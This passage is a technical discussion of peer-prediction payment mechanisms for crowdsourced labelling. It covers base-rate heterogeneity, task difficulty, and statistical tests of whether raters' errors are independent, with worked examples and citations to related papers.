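| 2 | −0.191 | 0.22 | 0.316 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.022 | 0.11 | 0.121 | 0 |
| Average | −0.078 | 0.147 | 0.186 | 0 |

CAH gets these results by subtracting the agreement that the actual penalty tasks would produce. For bonus task b, the modified Delta matrix is:

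Δ_b(i, j) = P_b(i, j) − average of P_s(i) × P_t(j) over all pairs of different tasks s and t other than b

The score matrix S_b follows the signs of Δ_b, and the organiser uses it for both the bonus task and the penalty tasks.

### What CAH guarantees

If both raters use one strategy for all tasks, the expected payment on bonus task b is:

payment = Σ Δ_b(i, j) × S_b(F(i), G(j))

This has the same form as in CA's proof, and honest reporting again counts every positive entry and no negative one. No pair of strategies can do better on any bonus task, so none can do better on average.

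Showing that ignoring the signal earns strictly less takes more work. The modified Delta matrix sums to zero overall but, unlike the ordinary one, not in every row and column, so a constant answer can earn something against an honest peer. In the three-task example, Alice earns 0.147 under CAH if she always says "yes" and 0.186 if she is honest. Reading the task and answering honestly is still her best strategy, but it earns her only 0.039 more per bonus task.

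*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* proves that CAH is informed truthful if every task's modified Delta matrix is symmetric and has no zero entries. The symmetry follows from assuming identical raters. Because the entries also sum to zero, some column must contain both a positive and a negative entry. If a rater always gives the same answer, either both entries count toward the score or neither does, whereas if raters are honest, only the positive one counts. The result needs only one such column on one task, so the condition is easy to meet.

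If the organiser doesn't know the distributions, they can estimate them from the reports. Raters can't gain by distorting the estimates, because the correct score matrix already gives them the highest payment they could get. The estimates may still be inaccurate, however. With n possible answers and m tasks, the theorem requires a number of raters per task that grows as (n/ε²) × log(m/δ). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no strategies earn raters more than ε above what they would get by reporting honestly.

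This leaves out a constant, so it doesn't give the exact number of raters, but n/ε² is already 800 for two answers and a tolerance of 0.05. Tasks of the same type can share data. If a type has M tasks, the number of raters needed per task is divided by the square root of M, so with 100 tasks, each needs a tenth as many raters as a single task would.

The calculation behind these numbers has a gap because it treats q raters on one task as a source of q² pairs drawn from the task's joint distribution. But every pair of raters at one café reports on the same fact, such as whether it has free wifi. However many raters visit, their reports can't show how common free wifi is among cafés, which the joint distribution is supposed to reflect. An organiser therefore needs several tasks of each type, or reports from earlier jobs.

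The theorem also assumes that the signals on different tasks are independent. This is doubtful for several questions about one restaurant, since a place that serves wine may be more likely to take reservations. Based on the payment formula, the organiser can adapt CAH by subtracting how often Alice sees i on one penalty question while Bob sees j on the other, instead of the product of their separate frequencies. The entries of the modified matrix still add up to zero, and honest raters still reach the upper limit. But this version doesn't prevent Alice from using what she learned from one question to answer another.

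### The maps-platform simulation

The paper tested CAH in a simulation based on user reports from the maps platform. A task type was a combination of a US region, a kind of business and a question. The 51 regions and four kinds of business made 204 pairs. There were 143 questions, but not every question applied everywhere, so each pair had an average of 102 questions, which gave about 20,885 task types in all. The simulation left out "not sure" answers because their meaning was unclear.

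The two mechanisms used for comparison score each task separately. One, the robust peer truth serum, pays more when raters agree on an answer that is rare overall. The other, by Kamble and colleagues, pays more when they agree on an answer that raters seldom agree on. The simulated raters reported truthfully, always said "yes", always said "no", or answered at random.

When 80% of raters were truthful and the other 20% all followed one of the alternatives, CAH paid a truthful rater more on average in all 204 pairs, even when it had to estimate its matrices from the reports. Under each of the other two mechanisms, random answering could pay better than the truth. Always saying "no" could also pay better under the peer truth serum.

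The simulation also included groups of raters who coordinate. Under CAH, universal honesty paid more than any of the three alternatives, no matter what share of raters adopted the alternative. Under the other mechanisms, groups of intermediate size could gain by answering at random.

These results are good evidence that CAH deters constant and random answers across realistic differences in base rates. They are weaker evidence on whether an organiser should prefer CAH to stratified CA, which the simulation did not include. The simulated raters also never took the question into account. On a platform with about 100 questions per kind of business, a lazy user is more likely to give each question its usual answer than to say "yes" to all of them.

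### When raters use a different strategy for each type

CAH's theorem assumes one strategy for all types, so it does not cover that user. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* acknowledges this limit with an example. Raters' signals agree 80% of the time on type A and 20% of the time on type B, and "yes" is equally common on both. Honest raters earn 0.30. The paper says that they could earn 0.50 by always reporting "yes" on type A and "no" on type B. As printed, that strategy pays 0 on average, because CAH rewards different answers on type B. The example works if both raters still say "yes" on type A but give opposite answers on type B, which earns them 0.50.

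The wine example is more worrying, because the raters don't need to coordinate. The modified Delta matrix for restaurants is:

| | Bob sees "yes" | Bob sees "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sees "yes" | 0.58 − 0.25 = 0.33 | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 |
| Alice sees "no" | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 | 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 |

Only two "yes" reports count as agreement on a restaurant, and by the same calculation only two "no" reports count on a café. Honest raters earn 0.33. If both raters instead always give the type's usual answer, they score 1 on every bonus task. The penalty tasks subtract only 0.25 on average, because the reports on them count only when both penalty tasks are of the same type as the bonus task. Each rater therefore earns 0.75.

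| | Both honest | Alice guesses from the type, Bob honest | Both guess from the type | Alice always "yes", Bob honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA, penalty tasks from all places | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |
| CA, penalty tasks from the same type | 0.065 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CAH | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

CAH can make guessing profitable where plain CA does not. Suppose 90% of restaurants and 70% of cafés serve wine. If Bob is honest and Alice says "yes" for every restaurant and "no" for every café, she earns 0.06 under plain CA, compared with about 0.115 for honest work. Under CAH, the same strategy earns her 0.31, compared with about 0.118 for honest work. Most of her answers for cafés are wrong, but CAH rewards two "no" reports on a café, and she seldom incurs the penalty for them.

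The paper calls it an open empirical question whether people would behave this way. Coordinated opposite answers seem far-fetched, but giving each type its usual answer is probably the first shortcut a bored rater would think of, and in the wine example it pays even if nobody else does it.

### Later work on strategies that vary by task

A later paper, *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023), may offer a solution. It studies raters whose report on one task can depend on what they saw on others. For instance, people taking multiple-choice tests tend to avoid giving the same letter many times in a row, and essay graders naturally compare essays with one another.

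Zhang and Schoenebeck show that such strategies can beat honesty under CA's scoring. In their counterexample, Alice and Bob answer the same two tasks, one of which is the bonus task. The penalty compares Alice's report on the bonus task with Bob's report on the other task. When there are three possible answers, numerical search turns up cases where Alice gains by considering both of her signals before reporting either, even though Bob is honest. This doesn't happen when there are only two possible answers.

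The repair changes which tasks the organiser compares. After shuffling the tasks separately for each rater, the organiser picks one task that both raters answered and another that only Bob answered. The organiser then scores Alice's report on the shared task against Bob's reports on both tasks. Since Alice has never seen Bob's other task, her signals from other tasks can't help her, and reporting honestly is her best response if Bob is honest.

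To rule out joint strategies as well, they propose the matching agreement mechanism. It asks whether Alice's report i fits better with Bob's report j on the shared task or with his report k on the other one:

Γ(i, j, k) = P(i, j) × P(Bob sees k) − P(i, k) × P(Bob sees j)

Alice receives 1 if this is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. Raters then cannot earn more with any other strategies than they would if everyone reported honestly, even if both raters use all their signals. When the organiser has to learn the probabilities from reports, the number of tasks needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, as it does for CA.

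None of this prevents raters from guessing by type. Zhang and Schoenebeck assume that tasks are independent and identically distributed and that raters can't tell them apart except through their signals. They explicitly rule out "cheap signals". In the wine example, the matching agreement mechanism pays 0.18 for honesty, 0.24 for guessing alone and 0.50 if both guess, the same as plain CA. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* keeps the same assumption about tasks. An organiser who worries about both problems could apply the matching agreement mechanism separately to each type.

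*Peer Neighborhood Mechanisms* (Richardson and Faltings, 2023) extends peer prediction to continuous quantities by dividing the possible answers into bins, shifting the bins at random and paying raters whose reports fall into the same bin. This helps if two people measure a temperature as 20.1 and 20.2 degrees. The neighbourhoods consist of similar answers, not similar tasks, so the method does not address tasks with different base rates.

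*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) takes a more useful approach, choosing penalty tasks by how they relate to the bonus task. Suppose Alice compares replies X and Y and prefers X. She should then expect a third reply, Z, to beat Y more often than it beats X. The organiser pays her for matching a rater who compares Z with Y and charges her for matching one who compares Z with X. The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium and pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy.

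They were motivated by comparisons, which are not alike in advance because the answers to some predict the answers to others. They write that all earlier multi-task mechanisms required identical tasks, but CAH did not. Their proof still assumes that, before anyone examines the replies, each is equally likely to win. A visible feature that predicts the winner, such as length, would violate that assumption.

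### Stratify or use CAH

The choice depends mainly on whether raters can see the types. If they can, the organiser should stratify, because this makes guessing unprofitable, whether raters do it alone or together. Stratifying lowers the payment for honest work, but the organiser can make up for this by raising the value of a point. Doing the same under CAH doesn't help, because it raises the reward for guessing in the same proportion.

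CAH is more attractive when the organiser knows the types but the raters don't. Suppose the organiser knows which chatbot wrote each reply but has removed the names, with the same odds as in the wine example. Raters then have to use one strategy for all replies, as the theorem assumes. When the peer is honest, honest work earns 0.33, which is 0.21 more than always saying "yes". The difference is 0.18 under plain CA and 0.065 under stratified CA. Plain CA also keeps its guarantee here, because raters can't tell the types apart, and it needs much less information. CAH's advantage over plain CA is small unless the organiser already has good data on each type.

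The hardest case is a project with many visible types and only one or two tasks of each. Stratifying is impossible, and CAH can't estimate its matrices unless earlier jobs supply the data. Merging types is a reasonable compromise if their Delta matrices and label frequencies are about the same. Reorganising the work may be better. On the maps platform, for example, a user could answer one question about several restaurants instead of many questions about one, and the other restaurants would supply the penalty tasks.

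After stratifying, the organiser should run the imaginary rater again within each type, using the features that remain visible. If she still earns noticeably more than zero, the types are too broad. A score near zero is reassuring only about the features the organiser included. Raters may notice others, and any feature that several of them notice can allow the same shortcut.

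## When some tasks are harder than others

Tasks can differ in difficulty even when their answers are equally easy to guess in advance. If raters can't tell which tasks are hard, the tasks look alike, but the raters' errors are not independent given the truth, because raters tend to make mistakes on the same tasks. If raters can tell, their errors may still be independent among tasks of equal difficulty, but the tasks no longer look alike.

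### Failing together on hard tasks

Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are easy to judge and half are hard. Alice and Bob are each right about 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Half of the replies in each group are good, and the raters' errors are independent within each group. The rest follows by calculation:

| | Easy replies | Hard replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater is right | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
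| Both are right | 0.9025 | 0.3025 | 0.6025 |
| Both would be right if errors were independent | 0.9025 | 0.3025 | 0.5625 |
| They agree | 0.905 | 0.505 | 0.705 |
| Payment for honest work under CA | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.205 |

Bob is wrong on 25% of all replies, but on 41% of the replies that Alice gets wrong. This is because Alice's mistake is a sign that the reply was hard, not because they talked to each other or used the same shortcut.

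The gap between 0.6025 and 0.5625 is the covariance, across replies, between Alice's chance of being right and Bob's. It is positive when raters struggle with the same tasks. It can be negative when they struggle with different ones. For example, if Alice were 95% accurate on recipes and 55% on legal advice, and Bob the reverse, they would agree on only 54.5% of replies.

In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) rely on the same distinction for AI models that classify text. They treat the models' answers as independent once the text is fixed, but allow errors to be correlated across texts.

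An organiser who assumes that raters' answers are independent given only the true answer will misjudge accuracy from the agreement rate. Alice and Bob agree 70.5% of the time, so the organiser would calculate that each is right 82% of the time, when each is actually right 75% of the time. The same calculation would give 65% for the two specialists, who are also right 75% of the time.

The organiser would also trust the final labels too much. With three raters like Alice, the independence model implies that the majority is right 91% of the time and that a unanimous label is right 99% of the time. The true figures are 78% and 92%.

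### Pay when raters cannot see the difficulty

The similar-task assumption concerns only what raters expect before they start work, so hidden difficulty doesn't violate it, and CA's proof applies to the average over easy and hard replies. Honest work earns an average of 0.205 points, and no other strategy earns more. If reading a reply takes five cents' worth of effort, a point must be worth more than about 24 cents for honest work to be worthwhile.

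Independent raters with 75% accuracy would earn only 0.125. Alice and Bob earn the other 0.08 because their errors are dependent. Dependent errors also raise the payment to raters who perceive only length, but Alice and Bob are judging quality, so their extra payment doesn't reward a shortcut.

It does make scores a poor measure of accuracy, though. Suppose Carol is right about 90% of the easy replies and 70% of the hard ones. Overall, she is right 80% of the time and Alice 75%, but when the organiser compares each of them with Bob, Carol scores 0.19 and Alice 0.205. Carol's advantage is on the hard replies, where Bob is close to guessing and seldom confirms that she is right.

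Scores also depend on which replies a rater receives. A rater who draws 13 easy replies out of 20 can expect to score 0.265 per reply, while an equally careful rater who draws 7 can expect 0.145. An organiser who dismisses the lowest scorers may therefore lose careful raters who drew fewer easy replies.

### Pay when raters can see it

If Alice can see which replies are hard, she knows that careful reading earns her 0.405 points on an easy reply and 0.005 on a hard one. Dasgupta and Ghosh warned that visible difficulty creates "clear incentives to shirk on harder tasks". If Alice marks every hard reply "good" without reading it, while Bob remains honest, her average payment falls only from 0.205 to 0.2025, and she avoids reading half the replies. If she values the effort of reading a hard reply at five cents, a point would have to be worth more than $10 to make reading it worthwhile.

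*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) models lower effort as extra noise in a rater's signals and looks for the payment rule that best encourages effort. It assumes that tasks are similar, so it doesn't address raters who put effort into easy tasks but little into hard ones.

Raters can earn still more if both mark every hard reply "good" and judge the easy ones honestly. They then agree on 95.25% of replies and match on 62.5% of the penalty comparisons, so each earns 0.3275, about 60% more than if both judged every reply honestly. Neither rater gains by going back to judging the hard replies honestly if the other doesn't.

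Raters can do this without seeing the difficulty in advance, as long as they notice while reading that a reply is hard. They often know when they are unsure, so difficulty that an organiser considers hidden may become apparent to them once they start work. Honest reporting is still Alice's best response to an honest Bob, but it is no longer the most profitable arrangement for the two of them. Alice knows how hard a reply seems to her but can't report it, just as she can't report the type of a place.

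CAH doesn't help here. Because "good" is equally common among easy and hard replies, it would make exactly the same payments as CA.

### Label models that include difficulty

An organiser can try to estimate difficulty from the labels themselves. The Rasch model, used in educational testing since the 1960s, gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty. The log-odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the difficulty. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) points out that using the model requires knowing which answers were correct, which the organiser of a labelling project doesn't know.

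Whitehill and colleagues removed that requirement in 2009 with GLAD, a model that estimates abilities, difficulties and true labels together. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) gives its formula:

P(rater is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability / difficulty))

GLAD divides ability by difficulty, while the Rasch model subtracts difficulty from ability, so they differ in how much better an abler rater does on hard tasks. In the example, a rater with twice Alice's ability under GLAD would be right about 99.7% of the easy replies but only 60% of the hard ones. Under the Rasch model, a rater who was right about 99.7% of the easy replies would be right about 96% of the hard ones. GLAD is more plausible if hard replies contain too little information for anyone to judge them, and Rasch is more plausible if judging them requires expertise that some raters have.

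GLAD also handles tasks with more than two possible answers poorly. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that in GLAD, a rater's accuracy on the hardest tasks approaches 50% however many possible answers there are, although a random guess among five would be right 20% of the time. The model also treats all wrong answers as equally likely.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rasch model and two extensions of it. One extension lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong raters from weak ones, and the other also allows for lucky guesses. The method starts with the majority labels, estimates rater abilities and task difficulties from them, uses those estimates to revise the labels, and repeats.

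The models were tested on six data sets with known answers by comparing their estimates with and without access to those answers. Estimates of rater ability were nearly the same both ways on all but one data set, which had only three labels per image. Estimates of difficulty were less reliable, and the guessing rate was the hardest to recover. The comparison shows how much worse the estimates are without the answers, but not that the models' account of difficulty is correct, because both versions use the same formula.

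The models gave the most accurate labels on four of the six data sets, but only by small margins. The example would lead us to expect small gains, because if all raters are like Alice, the majority label is the best guess for easy and hard replies alike. Knowing the difficulty then changes the organiser's confidence without changing any labels.

Difficulty matters more for the labels when raters have different strengths. On a hard reply, Carol's label should outweigh the labels of three raters like Alice who all disagree with her, but on an easy reply it should count for less than one of theirs. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (Mandal, Kong and colleagues, 2023) proves that using one weight per rater for all tasks can be much worse than using a separate weight per rater for each level of difficulty.

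Their method sorts the tasks by comparing the raters' labels on every pair of tasks. When two tasks are easy, most raters tend to give both the same label, or most tend to give them opposite labels, while labels on hard tasks look more random. Sorting the tasks first improved the labels on most of the data sets they tried. But the theory requires that every rater label every task and that there be enough raters for the number of tasks. These requirements may suit a hospital that hires radiologists, but not a crowd in which each person labels a small share of the tasks.

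In *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) provide the clearest evidence that the model should include task difficulty. They treat Dawid-Skene as the special case in which all tasks are equally difficult. They fitted several models to five dentists' ratings of roughly 4,000 X-rays, and to judgements by nearly 200 online workers about whether one sentence implied another. On both data sets, Dawid-Skene predicted split votes on more tasks than actually had them. Models with difficulty came closer, provided they also let raters have different error rates for the two answers. Models with difficulty but without separate error rates did substantially worse on the X-rays, so difficulty should supplement the confusion matrix, not replace it.

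### What these models cannot recover

A rater may label hundreds of tasks, but a task may receive only three labels. *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing* (2023) gives this imbalance as the reason a task's difficulty is much harder to estimate than a rater's skill. In the example, 23% of the replies with three matching labels are hard, and 16% of those with a split vote are easy.

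As in the earlier example of three raters with shared errors, the problem can't be detected from three labels per reply, because three raters like Alice produce the same pattern of labels as three independent raters with 82% accuracy. With four raters the patterns differ, since raters like Alice split evenly on 19% of replies, compared with 13% for the independent raters.

The labels alone also don't show whether the models' inferred answers are correct or all reversed. Wullschleger and colleagues point out that the two simpler models make the same predictions if every true label is reversed along with the signs of the abilities and difficulties. Starting from the majority vote resolves this if the majority is usually right. They also warn that raters with valid minority views may receive low ability scores.

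A split vote may also mean that a task is ambiguous and has no single right answer. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) gives each task a distribution of valid answers. In its model, each rater draws one of these answers and reports it with some error. If careful readers would split evenly between two replies, GLAD would classify the comparison as very hard, and an organiser might pay for extra effort that can't resolve the split.

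Better estimation can't recover information that the labels don't contain. In the simulations in *STABLEVAL* (2026), hard items increased the error of all three methods of combining labels. More labels help, but slowly. A single rater judges 95% of the easy replies correctly, and matching that accuracy on the hard ones would take a majority vote of about 270 raters.

### Repairs and their risks

**Random assignment** prevents raters from choosing the easy tasks, and over a long job it gives them similar mixes of easy and hard tasks. For a short job, the organiser should estimate difficulty beforehand, if possible, and give every rater the same mix. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose an assignment in which any two raters being compared share only one task. It shuffles the raters but not the tasks, and gives some raters a block of consecutive tasks. If the task list runs from easy to hard, one of these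 raters could receive only hard tasks, so the organiser should shuffle the tasks too.

Random assignment doesn't make raters put effort into the hard tasks they receive. It can also waste expertise, because a specialist in legal advice will spend much of her time rating recipes.

**Comparison within difficulty bands** means drawing the penalty tasks from replies of the same difficulty and judging each rater's scores against other scores in the same band. Two raters who mark every hard reply "good" then earn nothing on those replies. Unlike stratifying restaurants and cafés, this doesn't reduce what honest raters earn in the example, because both answers are equally common in each band.

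But it leaves honest work on a hard reply with an expected score of only 0.005, so a rater's score for the hard band is mostly luck. If every bonus task has its own penalty tasks, she needs about 8 easy replies, or about 80,000 hard ones, before her expected average is two standard deviations above zero.

The organiser also has to prevent raters from influencing the bands used to score them. If disagreement between Alice and Bob puts a reply in the hard band, they can change how the organiser scores them by changing their labels. It is safer to define the bands using other raters' labels or features of the reply.

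Paying more for hard tasks would restore the incentive in theory, but the organiser would have to multiply payments for hard tasks by 81 to make them as rewarding as easy ones. A rater could then gain or lose as much as 81 points on a single chance match, when her expected payment is 0.405.

Large multipliers also make shortcuts more attractive. If Alice and Bob both judge hard replies by length, and half of those replies are long, they earn 0.50 on each before the multiplier, a hundred times the reward for honest work. Difficulty bands don't prevent this, because length varies within each band. A flat supplement for hard replies avoids the large swings and pays raters for their time, but they receive it whether or not they read the replies.

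Improving the labels on hard tasks is usually better than multiplying their payments. If training or more time raised both raters' accuracy on hard replies from 55% to 65%, honest work would earn 0.045 points instead of 0.005. Alice would also earn 0.045 without improving if the organiser compared her with an expert who is right 95% of the time. Either way, a point would have to be worth about $1.11 instead of $10. Experts are expensive, so the organiser should use them mainly on the hard replies, where comparing ordinary raters with each other gives them the least incentive to work honestly.

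## Testing whether raters' errors are independent

CA's truthfulness guarantee doesn't need independent errors, so these tests are for organisers who want to measure accuracy, estimate error rates or combine labels. If they wrongly assume independence, adding raters doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) that a voting rule that assumes independence can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong however many AI judges vote, even if each judge does better than chance.

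The best evidence on whether raters' errors are independent comes from gold-labelled tasks, whose right answers the organiser knows. Without them, the organiser can only check whether independent errors could have produced the labels, and that check misses some kinds of dependence.

### With gold-labelled tasks

1. Draw a random sample of tasks, obtain reliable answers for them, and have at least two raters label each one.
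2. Separate the replies that are truly good from those that are truly bad.
3. Within each group, calculate the correlation between Alice's labels and Bob's. If their errors are independent, it should be zero apart from chance.
4. To see how large a correlation chance could produce, shuffle Bob's labels within each group many times and recalculate it.

The second step prevents false alarms. Suppose Alice and Bob are both lenient, so each correctly labels 95% of good replies and 65% of bad ones, and their errors are independent given the true answer. If the organiser marked every label right or wrong but pooled the good and bad replies, the errors would have a correlation of 0.14, because both raters make most of their mistakes on bad replies.

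In the earlier example of easy and hard replies, the correlation within each true answer is 0.04 / 0.1875, or about 0.21. With 85 gold-labelled tasks, a correlation of that size would reach the usual 5% significance level only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the organiser needs about 170 tasks. Stronger dependence takes fewer tasks to detect. About 50 would be enough for a correlation of 0.39, the average that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports for the errors of nine AI judges.

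Adding raters can be cheaper than adding gold labels. If four raters label every gold-labelled task, the organiser can average the correlations of all six pairs, and about 40 tasks are enough in the easy-and-hard example.

Finding no significant correlation between raters' errors doesn't prove that they are independent. With two raters and 170 tasks, the margin of error on the correlation is about 0.15. For raters who are right 75% of the time, a correlation of 0.15 would add about 0.056 to the CA payment, almost half of the 0.125 they would earn if their errors were independent.

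*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) describes a more general version of this test. The organiser codes "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0, then takes each label and subtracts the rater's average label on tasks with the same true answer. The organiser then multiplies the remainders of two or more raters on the same task and averages the products over tasks. If the raters' errors are independent, every average should be close to zero. Products of three or four remainders can reveal dependence that doesn't show up in any pair.

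Gold-labelled tasks can bias the result in either direction. Organisers may prefer tasks with obvious answers, because those are the easiest to verify. In the example, a gold-labelled set of only easy replies would show no correlation. Mistakes in the gold labels raise the measured correlation, because careful raters appear to be wrong on the same tasks. If 5% of the gold labels are wrong, two independent raters with 80% accuracy will show a correlation of about 0.10.

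### Counting what can be tested without gold labels

Without gold labels, the organiser sees only how often each combination of labels occurs. Three raters who label each reply good or bad can produce eight combinations. The frequencies must add up to one, so only seven can vary freely. The independence model also has seven unknowns: the share of replies that are good and, for each rater, the chance of labelling a good reply "good" and the chance of labelling a bad reply "good". The model can therefore usually fit the labels perfectly, whether or not the raters' errors are independent.

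| Raters | Possible answers | Free frequencies | Unknowns | Left over for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 31 | 11 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 26 | 20 | 6 |

Labels from three yes-or-no raters can still occasionally show that errors aren't independent. *Tensors of Nonnegative Rank Two* (Allman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2013) proves that the labels fit the model if and only if certain inequalities hold. One is that the product of the three pairs' covariances can't be negative. Suppose Alice's ratings are positively correlated with both Bob's and Carol's, but Bob's and Carol's are negatively correlated with each other because Bob likes long replies and Carol likes short ones. No set of confusion matrices could produce this pattern if errors were independent. But the easy-and-hard example satisfies all the inequalities, so passing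 this test is weak evidence of independence.

If Dan joins the other three raters, independence imposes equations as well. The organiser can arrange the probabilities of the 16 label combinations in a four-by-four table, with a row for each pair of labels from Alice and Bob and a column for each pair from Carol and Dan. Under independence, this table is the sum of one table for good replies and one for bad replies, each with rows that are all proportional to one another. The combined table therefore has a rank of at most two, meaning that at most two of its rows are linearly independent. In the easy-and-hard example its rank is three.

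Using several batches of tasks can partly make up for having few raters. Two raters and two batches with different shares of good replies give six free frequencies and six unknowns. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* describes this arrangement, the Hui-Walter paradigm, for two medical tests given to two populations. A third batch would leave two spare frequencies for testing. However, the method assumes that each rater is equally accurate in every batch, which is doubtful if one chatbot's replies are harder to judge than another's.

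### Comparing covariances

Some of these equations are easy to check by hand. If "good" counts as 1 and "bad" as 0, the covariance of Alice's and Bob's labels is the "good"–"good" entry of their Delta matrix. Under independence, it equals h(1 − h) × d(Alice) × d(Bob), as before. Each rater therefore contributes one factor, √(h(1 − h)) × d, which is the same whoever she is paired with. Multiplying the covariances of two pairs that together include all four raters uses each factor once, so the result shouldn't depend on how the organiser pairs them:

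cov(Alice, Bob) × cov(Carol, Dan) = cov(Alice, Carol) × cov(Bob, Dan) = cov(Alice, Dan) × cov(Bob, Carol)

Suppose half of the replies are good and all four raters are right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, every covariance is 0.0625 and every product is about 0.0039. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob attended the same misleading training session, which raises their covariance to 0.1025. The first product, which includes their covariance, rises to 0.0064, while the other two stay the same. The organiser would need about 1,000 tasks to detect this difference 80% of the time, compared with 170 if the tasks had gold labels.

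Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, use this comparison to find dependence among classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. They assume that each classifier relies on one hidden source of information, which several classifiers may share. For every pair of classifiers, they compare the products for all choices of two other classifiers and add up the differences. A high total suggests that the pair shares a source.

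One test of the method used 124 programs that detect cancer mutations in DNA and more than 100,000 items whose true answers were later released. Pairs with high totals had strongly dependent errors. This is encouraging, but few labelling projects have so much data. In a simulation with 20 classifiers and 10,000 items, the method worked nearly as well as possible when up to six classifiers shared a source. It did worse with larger groups because it could no longer reliably identify which classifiers belonged together.

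### What the covariances miss

The covariance test does not detect hidden difficulty that affects all raters equally. With four raters like Alice in the easy-and-hard example, every pair has a covariance of 0.1025, so the three products are equal. Independent raters who are right 82% of the time would have the same covariances.

The difference appears when the organiser counts how the four votes split:

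| Votes | Raters with hidden difficulty | Independent raters with 82% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 47.4% | 45.4% |
| Three against one | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| Two against two | 19.1% | 13.1% |

Detecting the difference in unanimous votes alone would take nearly 5,000 tasks. The other rows differ more, so a test of all 16 combinations needs only about 350 tasks. The organiser fits the independence model and measures how far the observed frequencies are from the fitted ones. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the organiser then simulates labels from the fitted model and repeats the calculation.

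This test also works for a crowd whose members each label only a few tasks, if the organiser assigns four members to each task at random. The covariance test doesn't work for such a crowd. If the organiser numbers the four labels on each task in random order, every pair of positions has the same covariance on average, however dependent the errors are.

No test of the labels can reveal a source that all the raters share. Suppose all four raters judge replies by length and occasionally misjudge it. If their mistakes are independent, their labels will look exactly like those of four raters who judge quality and occasionally make mistakes. The independence model will fit perfectly, with length in place of the true answer. The model that Jaffe and colleagues use has the same limitation when every classifier depends on one source.

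Without gold labels, the organiser can detect a shared source only if at least two raters agree with each other for some other reason. One rater who judges quality isn't enough, because her labels also fit a model in which she is a poor judge of length. Even with two such raters, the labels don't show which group is right. If Alice and Bob judge length while Carol and Dan judge quality, the organiser can see that the four don't all judge the same thing, but the explanation would fit the labels equally well with "length" and "quality" swapped.

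### Finding the dependent pair

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without knowing which patients are ill. They often fit the independence model first and then look for pairs of tests that it explains badly. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* lists several such checks, including the residual correlation plot, which shows the difference between each pair's observed correlation and the correlation the fitted model predicts.

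In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) examined how well these checks work. They simulated four diagnostic tests and made the results of the first two correlated in people who were ill. They varied the tests' accuracy, the share of people who were ill, the strength of the correlation and the number of people, and simulated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations.

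The three overall checks detected a problem in 42% to 59% of the data sets with 500 people, and in 80% to 87% of those with 5,000. Residual correlation plots flagged the pair that was actually dependent only 12% of the time, but flagged the other two tests 65% of the time.

The covariance equation helps explain why the misfit can appear in the wrong pair. If cov(Alice, Bob) × cov(Carol, Dan) is too large, the excess could come from either pair. Okkaoglu and colleagues found that the fitted model tends to match the pair that agrees most often, which is usually the dependent one. In one of their settings, the dependent tests agreed 87% of the time and the fitted model predicted 86%. The other two tests agreed 82% of the time, but the model predicted only 79%, so the misfit appeared in that pair. The plots identified the right pair more reliably when the other two tests were much more accurate.

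The wrong model also makes the dependent raters look better than they are. Across all the simulations, its estimate of how often the two dependent tests detected the illness was typically about nine percentage points too high. An organiser who uses these checks to decide whom to trust could therefore blame the two independent raters and reward the dependent ones.

Adding a dependence term for every pair of raters can introduce more unknowns than the data can determine. Four raters form six pairs, so allowing a separate covariance for good and bad replies adds 12 unknowns, but only six frequencies are left over to estimate them. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that such terms can leave the model without a unique solution. An organiser usually has to decide beforehand which raters are likely to share errors,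 for example because they had the same training.

### Independence given more than the true answer

Egami and Shin suggest a weaker assumption. They consider researchers who use several AI models to label texts and then use the labels in a statistical analysis, such as a comparison of political advertising on Facebook and television. Their method needs at least three labels per text. It requires the labels' errors to be independent given the true answer, the text's observed features (such as its length or language) and the other variables in the analysis, rather than given the true answer alone. Each label's accuracy may vary with those features.

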